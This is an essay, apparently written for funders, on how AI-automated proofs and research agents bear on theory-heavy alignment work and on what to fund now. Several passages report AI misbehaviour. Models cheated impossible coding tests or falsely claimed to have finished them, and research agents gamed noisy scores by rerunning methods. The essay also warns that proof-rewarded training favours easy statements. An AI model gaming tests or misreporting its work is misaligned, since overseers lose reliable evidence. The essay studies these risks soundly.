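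One hard problem is working out what a measurement implies. Nobody can safely release a powerful system to see whether it causes a catastrophe, so researchers test it in artificial situations, study weaker models, and must judge how much they can infer from the results about the real system. The other is combining pieces of evidence that may share a mistake.

A made-up example shows how much a shared mistake can matter. Suppose people initially think there is a 50% chance that a new system is unsafe. Ten papers each report a test that a safe system always passes and an unsafe one passes half the time. If the system passes all ten and the tests are independent, the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten tests depend on one theory of how such systems behave, and the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case an unsafe system passes every test. If the system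 passes all ten, the chance that it is unsafe is then about 9%, and passing another hundred tests based on the same theory would barely change it.

Human researchers make such mistakes too. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, until experiments and Einstein's theory persuaded them to give it up. Science recovers from such mistakes by trying again, but in alignment the test that exposes a mistake may be the release of a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI would make undetected errors more likely:

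- **Pressure to please.** Training rewards AI systems for work that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain are mostly ones that the judges miss.
- **Alien mistakes.** AI systems make errors that people don't expect. For example, an AI system might put a secret test of a model in a file named "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model.
- **Correlated research.** Many copies of one model share the same weights and training data, so they are likely to go wrong together.
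- **Volume.** AI systems can produce far more research than people can read carefully, and a larger pile of evidence has more hidden connections.
- **Arguments beyond human understanding.** Solutions for very powerful systems may use concepts that people can't follow.

Some of these errors already occur, though they are still relatively easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own evaluations on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases.

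They see two ways to train AI systems for work that people are bad at judging. Developers could train them on related tasks that people judge well and hope the skill carries over. Or they could break a hard question into easier ones, for example by having two AI systems debate it until they reach a point that a person can settle. But debate works best when the answers to the easier questions logically imply the answer to the hard one, and there is no good existing way to combine uncertain answers that may share a mistake.

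Carlsmith is more hopeful that skills will carry over. He would train a model on problems of one difficulty and test it on harder ones that people can still judge, as evidence of how it would do on problems they cannot. Bowkis and colleagues reply that success on a training task is only as informative as the test of whether the skill carries over, and that no reliable test exists for the tasks that matter. This is their main disagreement, since both count mathematics among the work that people can check. People can measure how well skills carry over from easy proofs to hard ones, but they have no comparable series of definitions graded from easy to hard.

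### What a checked proof removes

Checked proofs remove all five of these problems from the proof itself, but leave most of them in the choice of what to prove.

| Why AI errors are hard to spot | Inside a checked proof | In the choice of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to please | The kernel applies the same rules however persuasive the text is | A draft still has to please a reviewer |
| Alien mistakes | The kernel rejects every invalid step, however strange | A definition can be wrong in a way nobody thinks to check |
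| Correlated research | The same model can write every proof without harm | Models tend to misread a requirement in the same way |
| Volume | The kernel can check millions of lines | People still have to read the definitions and theorem statements |
| Arguments beyond human understanding | Nobody has to understand a proof to rely on it | People can't approve a definition they don't understand |

This helps a lot with work such as verifying Signal's encryption, where the proofs were enormous and people had little to review. It helps least with agent theory, which has fewer proofs and more definitions.

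Stopping AI systems from cheating in proofs may even increase the pressure on definitions. A model that can't get a false proof past the kernel can still earn credit by proving something easier than people wanted. A specification that merely describes faulty code, like some in the study by Wang and colleagues, allows this even without any intent to deceive. If developers reward a model for statements it can prove, training will favour statements that are easy to prove, whether or not they are the right ones.

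Proofs make evidence much easier to combine. Ten suggestive tests bring the risk down to 0.1% only if their errors are independent, and people may not know whether they are. By contrast, the conclusion of a valid proof can be wrong only if at least one of its premises is. If a proof has five premises, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, its conclusion has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, because the chance that at least one premise is wrong can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. This limit holds whether or not the premises tend to fail together. People therefore don't need to work out how the errors are related, which is the part of a safety assessment that Bowkis and colleagues think nobody can yet do reliably.

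To use this rule, someone has to estimate the 1% for each premise. Engineers can run tests to estimate it for a premise about a processor, but for a premise like "this model of society includes every serious harm", the estimate is itself a judgement that people may get badly wrong. The rule also helps only if the conclusion is what people care about. A proof that a sandbox has no exits establishes almost exactly what they want to know about it. Nobody has proved that a large neural network has no hidden aims, so assessing that still requires combining many uncertain pieces of evidence.

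### What delegation has achieved

Two studies from the summer of 2026 used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to do alignment and AI research, and got very different results. In the more encouraging one, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five agents one failure at a time to fix in a small open model. The ten failures included deception and *sycophancy* (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). Each agent proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training the model, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

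For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved the model on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures, from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for the human ideas.

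The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' best method was also picked from about 150, so luck probably raised its score. Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. All ten methods lowered the model's score on a test of following instructions, though none by enough for the researchers' check to detect a real loss. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results, which suggests that people were not needed to choose the method once they had chosen the tests.

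Some of the details support the warnings from the AI Security Institute. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same approach, which came from a well-known earlier paper. If that approach had a flaw that the tests missed, nearly all the methods would have shared it. Chen and colleagues also flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of these cases, the agent reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

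Repeated attempts would not count as cheating in proof search, because a proof found on the thousandth attempt is as valid as one found on the first. Test scores are noisy, so the best of many attempts looks better than it is. This gives theory an advantage over experiments, since people can let AI systems try as often as they like. Repeated attempts become a problem again if the systems are also allowed to change the statement, since they could keep trying new specifications until they found one that was easy to prove.

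In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65% in an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. This comes close to the plan that Carlsmith and the AI Security Institute discuss, in which one generation of AI systems helps to align the next. But the result depends on how reliable the audit is, and after its models had been involved in cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that it had no warning of misalignment this severe from its pre-release audits.

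In the less encouraging study, the agent had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as conference submissions. They scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

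The agents did all the engineering without human help, setting up experiments, using hundreds of hours of computing and fixing nearly every technical fault. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had not expected this. The agents made mistakes in interpreting the results. One question was how to detect when a model is given data unlike the data it can handle. The agent tried six signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

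On the other question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents used less than half of their budget for model use, even though they could see what was left and their instructions encouraged them to spend it. When reviews were unfavourable, they added caveats to their claims instead of looking for a better idea. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

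This is weak evidence about AI research in general. It covers only two questions, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI system had written the papers. The two studies also differed in ways other than the score, since one used teams that shared their findings. Still, as Carlsmith's categories would lead us to expect, the same model did well when a score showed whether an idea had worked and badly when it had to judge that for itself. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

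Neither study was about mathematics, but theory-heavy programmes involve both kinds of work. Proof search resembles the work in the first study, except that checking a proof is more reliable than any benchmark. Inventing a definition resembles the work in the second, because someone has to notice that an approach is hopeless and think of another. Agent theorists who delegated the invention of definitions today could expect AI systems to settle early on a familiar definition and then prove a great deal about it.

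Kirgis and colleagues did find one promising sign for drafting. Each agent could send its paper to a separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished document. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. It even pointed out that six failed signals do not show that no signal works. But it also listed many minor complaints, which the agent gave about as much weight as the serious ones.

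This suggests that AI systems may be better at criticising definitions than at writing them. Theorists could use an AI critic without trusting it, since they can check each objection themselves. But both papers in the study were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. To find out whether AI reviewers can recognise good work, someone would have to give them strong and weak definitions without saying which were which.

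## What to fund now

A funder who is sure that AI will soon do most proof work still has to choose what to fund today. Paying people now for work that AI systems will do cheaply next year wastes most of the money. But anything those systems will need and can't produce themselves may be worth more next year than it is now.

### Substitutes and complements

As AI proof search gets cheaper, there is less need for specialists who write Lean proofs by hand and more need for people who can say precisely what is worth proving, because a good question now gets an answer sooner and for less money. For example, the hand-written Lean statement of the natural latents conjecture became more useful once AI systems could prove the conjecture.

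In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, published in March, Africa (2026) expected AI to do nearly all well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months, including proofs whose strategy is already clear. He expected AI to make people perhaps twice as productive at formalization, by which he means turning a fuzzy concern into a precise and tractable question, with no big jump before about September 2027. He thought AI would take longest to learn to judge which research directions matter. He therefore advises funders to stop paying for people who carry out well-specified work and to pay for those who can choose and formulate the questions.

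Part of this forecast has already proved too cautious. Africa expected mathematics to lag behind experimental machine learning by 6 to 12 months, but seven months later OpenAI's model was solving research problems that specialists could not. His forecast about formalization has less evidence because he knew of no benchmark for the skill, though Wentworth and Lorell's experience with AI systems supports it.

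Some complements are not worth funding now, because a company may pay for them anyway or a funder may be able to buy them at the last minute.

### How ARIA dropped £18 million of AI training

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is the clearest case of a funder acting on this distinction. The £59 million programme runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Under the original plan, some teams would build the mathematical language and software for world models, specifications and certificates. One organisation would train AI systems to use that software, and other teams would apply the results in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

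To find the organisation that would do the training, ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. It then opened the competition to everyone, offering a single grant of £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget. The deadline was 1 October 2025.

ARIA never awarded the grant. In an interview that ARIA published on 28 November, David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explained that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected, and that METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. He now expected many of the capabilities the grant would pay for to arrive soon "by default". With the deadline close, he told two colleagues that he would probably choose no team. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed. Dalrymple admits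 it had not occurred to him that they could stop so late in the process.

The £18 million went to the tools instead. ARIA also widened the tools' purpose, from checking the controllers of physical systems to covering software, computer chips, groups of AI agents and less formal kinds of knowledge as well.

In 2026 ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but let existing ones finish. It had wanted these projects to demonstrate a much safer way of offering powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. This assumed that companies might not make the riskiest AI systems openly available. According to Ammann's programme page, AI progress has falsified that assumption.

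Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, gave a second reason for the new direction in May: a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards had become less likely. ARIA had hoped that its demonstrations would help bring about such an agreement, and a demonstration is worth much less if nobody will act on it in time. Even a true complement can therefore lose its value for reasons unrelated to what AI can do.

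A year later, the decision to cancel the training grant looks right. General-purpose models from commercial companies have since carried out verification projects as large as Signal's without a specialised system from ARIA. But ARIA also wanted the grant to go to a non-profit that would set new standards for governance and security in AI development. Cancelling the grant gave that up too, and better models don't replace it.

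The new plan has to pass the same test. Ammann's £20 million call for proposals, published in May, offers three to six teams about £2.5–3.5 million each to build and verify software that matters for security. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft already do this kind of work and have growing reasons to do more. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that on 22 October governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. ARIA's money adds little if it pays for software that a large company would verify anyway, but it should matter more for software without a rich owner. ARIA's suggestions include the network defences of critical infrastructure, which may qualify, and the software that runs AI models, which probably doesn't.

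ARIA has at least made it easier to change course than the £18 million grant would have, since that grant would have tied one organisation to one agenda. The teams work in eight-week cycles: six weeks to build and verify something, one week for a separate team of attackers to try to break it, and one week to choose a new target with ARIA. If AI progress makes a target trivial, a team loses only a few weeks.

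### Preparing now or waiting

Suppose a theory-heavy alignment programme asks for £20 million to prepare for better AI, by hiring people and building tools. Call a window useful if AI can do most of the programme's proof work while people still have time to apply the results. The calculation below uses these numbers:

- The chance that a useful window opens is 40%.
- If it opens and the programme has not prepared, the programme has a 5% chance of succeeding.
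- If it opens and the programme has prepared, the chance is 10%.
- If no window opens, the programme fails either way.

Preparing adds 5 percentage points in the 40% of cases where it matters, so the expected gain is 0.4 × 5 = 2 points. These numbers are only illustrative, though Christiano's estimate for ARC's programme is also roughly 10%.

The case for waiting is that a funder will know more in a year. If the funder can tell by then whether the window has opened, and pays only if it has, it will spend £8 million on average instead of £20 million and can use the savings elsewhere. But the programme will start later, so the same money may do less.

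| When the funder pays | Gain if the window opens | Expected gain | Expected cost | Expected gain per £10m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 points | 2 points | £20m | 1 point |
| In a year, if starting late does great harm | 1 point | 0.4 points | £8m | 0.5 points |
| In a year, if starting late does little harm | 4 points | 1.6 points | £8m | 2 points |

Waiting is better value if a late start keeps more than 40% of the benefit (here, more than 2 of the 5 points), because the threshold equals the chance that a window opens. Funders who prepare now pay even if no window opens, while those who wait pay only if one does but lose some of the benefit to the delay. So a funder who thinks a window is almost certain should prepare now, while one who gives it a 10% chance should delay anything that would keep more than a tenth of its value. Falling prices strengthen the case for waiting. If the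 preparations cost half as much in a year, a late start has to keep only 20% of the benefit.

Waiting is less attractive than this suggests, because there will be no clear signal that the window has opened. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could only roughly estimate the company's speed-up. A funder who waits for clear evidence will get it only after part of the window has passed.

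Grants take time as well. ARIA published its cybersecurity call on 20 May and planned to start the projects on 1 September, fifteen weeks later. A grant process of that length would use up more than a third of a nine-month window, even if it began when the window opened. Funding plans also change. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) promised a new round of applications for the summer of 2026. Later, in *The Alignment Project*, it described a similar round in 2026 as unlikely.

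Holding money back works best if the funder decides in advance who will get it and what evidence will release it. An agreement with a particular group could be ready to sign within days. A general reserve would be a mistake if the money then had to go through an ordinary competition. AI may speed up the reading of applications, but the funder must still be willing to commit.

### People who formulate problems

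Delay does the most harm to training. An experienced researcher can begin within months of getting a grant, but it takes years to train someone to turn a vague worry about AI into a mathematical question worth answering. AI can suggest twenty formal versions of an idea in a few minutes, but people still have to notice when even the best one fails to capture the idea, because models have not been reliable at that.

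ARIA already funds some of these people. The projects listed in Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI* include Dovetail Research, led by Alfred Harwood, who helped find the flaw in the first proof about natural latents. They also include Vanessa Kosoy's attempt to build a theory of alignment on the mathematics of learning. ARIA's seed grants are worth at most £500,000 each, so the cancelled £18 million would have paid for at least 36.

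Funding people would be a mistake if AI learned to invent good concepts before those people had done much. This risk is serious for anyone who starts training today, because a student who needs three years would be ready at the end of 2029, a year after the AI Futures Project's median date for a superhuman AI researcher (December 2028). A funder who takes such forecasts seriously should prefer people who are already good at inventing concepts, and might pay to free them from teaching or other jobs. Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists who could change field within a year are the next best choice.

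The other risk is choosing the wrong people. Africa would hire many researchers with what he calls good taste, but he has low confidence in this advice. Nobody has a good test for taste, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's attempt to draw mathematicians into alignment a decade ago had little success. Funders can limit the loss by making small grants and deciding after a year whether to renew them, which is long enough to see whether someone's questions interest other theorists.

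### Specification tools

Tools that help people write and check specifications take from a few months to several years to build. A program that shows users two candidate requirements and a case where they differ is a small project. ARIA's common language for world models is a large one. Ammann's list of funded projects includes 22 teams working on the language's theory, and ARIA wants to combine their results into one definition about as long as a dissertation.

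AI will write most of the code for these tools. Companies will also pay for tools that help customers specify ordinary software, since verified code is already a commercial product. Public funders should therefore concentrate on work with no obvious customer, such as open test collections that show whether a specification matches what people meant. ARIA is funding a team at the company Galois to build one collection of this general kind, a large software verification benchmark called FV-Spec. Specifications for alignment need such tests even more, and there is no commercial market for products aimed at agent theorists.

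The main risk is building tools for the weaknesses of today's models. Feedback from a verifier helped the weaker models in Wang and colleagues' study but not GPT-5.5, so a tool designed around that feedback would soon have been out of date. Part of ARIA's plan carries the same risk. Ammann argues that existing proof software was designed for human users, and that AI agents need a new database to work on enormous proofs in parallel. But Google DeepMind's agents wrote the enormous Signal proofs in ordinary Lean, so existing software can handle larger proofs than its critics expected. The new database could still make such work much faster, but it is no longer clear that large proofs require it.

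The parts of a tool that record human judgements will stay useful longer than the rest. For example, a collection of requirements that experts approved and later found to be wrong, with the reason for each failure, will be as useful with the models of 2028 as with today's. Theorists who have abandoned a definition already have some of this material in their notes and could publish it within weeks.

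Attacking finished systems also tests specifications, because a successful attack on verified software must exploit something that the specification or the description of the machine left out. ARIA has set aside £2–3 million, or 10–15% of the cybersecurity call, for its team of attackers. AI will make these attacks cheaper, so the money should pay for more of them in each cycle.

### Problem lists and computing credits

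AI can easily produce a list of open problems, as Levine's collection shows, so paying someone to write a longer one would be a mistake. Careful selection of problems is scarcer. A useful list would give each problem a formal statement that a person had checked, and a sentence on what would change if the answer were yes or no. ARC's conjecture about coincidences in circuits would belong on such a list. A few theorists could make a first version in a couple of months, and they would learn from the attempt which parts of their programmes they can't yet state precisely.

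A good list of problems can also attract money from others. Dalrymple says AI companies are eager for difficult new tasks to train their models on, so they might work on the problems at their own expense. Outsiders may also work on them, as they did with natural latents, where the prize was only $500.

Computing credits need the least preparation, since anyone can buy them in a day. Leech and colleagues' rough figures imply that each solved family of problems costs $1,100 to $11,000, if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones. At that price, $1 million would solve about 90 to 900 families. The $100 million of computing that Kumar has in mind would solve at least 9,000, and no theory-heavy programme has anywhere near that many worth solving. Harder problems cost more, but even at a hundred times the $11,000 figure, $100 million would solve about 90.

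Verifying software uses much more computing. ARIA expects each of its cybersecurity teams to spend up to £200,000 on computing per eight-week cycle. About eight cycles fit between September 2026 and the end of November 2027, so a team could spend up to about £1.6 million, roughly half of a typical grant. Each team has only two to four people, so it may well spend more on computing than on salaries.

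In most cases, though, buying credits in advance is a mistake. Models improve and prices fall, so the same money will buy better proofs later, and a late start loses almost nothing. It may still be worth negotiating guaranteed access now and paying for use when the problems are ready, because a group with a contract could keep working if companies agreed to slow down or began to keep their best models to themselves.

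### Experiments, or more time

A funder could instead back experimental safety work. Its advantage is that researchers can test a new training method within days. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to pay for some of it, since customers don't want a model that deceives them. But AI can substitute for much of the human labour here too, as the results of Anthropic's automated researchers suggest. Anyone funding experiments now should mainly fund the people who design the tests, and tests that companies would rather not run.

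Theory matters most if existing methods break down. If the chance of that is 25%, the middle of Christiano's range, then on the illustrative numbers the 2 percentage points that £20 million buys for theory shrink to roughly half a point, a 1 in 200 chance that the money makes the difference. To do as well, experimental work would have to lower the 25% chance of breakdown by about half a point.

Nobody can measure either effect that finely, but current spending is relevant. In October the British government announced an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models before release. That is twice the budget of the Safeguarded AI programme. The next £20 million for testing will probably add less than the first £20 million, while £2 million could transform a theory group of five researchers. But theory groups may be small because few of their ideas have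 worked. Moving money from experiments to theory would be a mistake if existing methods need only modest improvements.

Funders could also support work that might give researchers more time, such as independent measurements like METR's, or technical methods that would let companies and countries check that others had slowed down. In the example, raising the chance of a useful window from 40% to 50% adds 1 percentage point to the chance of success for a programme that has prepared, but only half a point for one that has not. Preparation and time therefore make each other more valuable. More time would also help everyone else who works on safety, so these figures understate its value.

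AI can help to design the checks but can't supply the political agreement, and the lead time is impossible to predict. ARIA planned around an international agreement, but within about two years it had given up on getting one in time. Spending to gain time would be a mistake if companies never slowed down, or if slowing down also took away theorists' access to good provers.

### Who is paying now

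Few funders have a budget for theory-heavy alignment programmes as such. The main sources of money overlap with them to different degrees:

- **ARIA** had allocated all the money for Safeguarded AI's tools by May 2026. In late November ARIA's *Funding* page still listed the £20 million cybersecurity call as open, with reviews every quarter. It also listed Scaling Trust, a £49.8 million programme on how AI agents can deal with one another securely, part of which pays for research on provable guarantees.
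- **The Alignment Project**, which AISI runs with governments, companies and charities, gave more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the funders can add computing. AISI says that £5.6 million came from OpenAI. The projects include mathematics and learning theory. In one of them, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, so that developers can better predict what they will get.
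- **The AI for Math Fund** supports AI for mathematics in general, with XTX Markets as its founding donor. Renaissance Philanthropy (2025) announced another $13.5 million, which brought the total to $31.5 million. Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* places the new round in March 2026, so the date on the announcement is probably a slip.
- **Schmidt Sciences** invited proposals on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of advanced AI in its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*. It offered up to $1 million for smaller projects and $1 million to more than $5 million for larger ones, over one to three years.

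These amounts can't simply be added up, because some overlap (ARIA also contributes to the Alignment Project, for example) and much of the money goes to cybersecurity or experiments. Of the items listed, better AI for mathematics most clearly substitutes for work that AI companies are doing anyway, though the fund may still support tools and data that they neglect.

In his May forum post, Kumar put total investment in the organisations he could think of at $105–145 million. These were ARIA, the verification company Theorem, and two groups that work on generating specifications and getting better work out of models. The figure is rough because it came from a language model, GPT-5.5 Pro. It includes $79 million for the whole of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which leaves $26–66 million for the others. Kumar called the total minuscule compared with the $37–100 billion a year that he expects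 from philanthropists soon. But the total covers several years of spending rather than one, and nobody knows how much of the new money would go to AI safety.

Kumar thinks the tightest limits are talent and institutions, not money. Africa mentions that Google DeepMind has difficulty filling theory posts even though it can afford them. The Alignment Project's first round seems to show a shortage of money, since AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, judged 101 good enough to develop into full proposals, and funded only 60. But those applications came from every field that bears on alignment, and very few may have come from people who could formulate problems in agent theory.

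The shortage of institutions is easier to see. Someone has to choose the problems, run the provers, read the results and tell the theorists which of their ideas have failed. A university group rarely has staff for all of this, and AI companies mostly do it for their own purposes. ARIA's cancelled non-profit might have become such an institution, although its task would have been to train models. Founding an organisation, hiring staff and earning researchers' trust usually takes more than a year, so a funder who wants one ready for a short window has to start before knowing whether the window will open. The organisation could begin with a few people and a modest computing budget, and grow only if the theorists bring it enough good questions.
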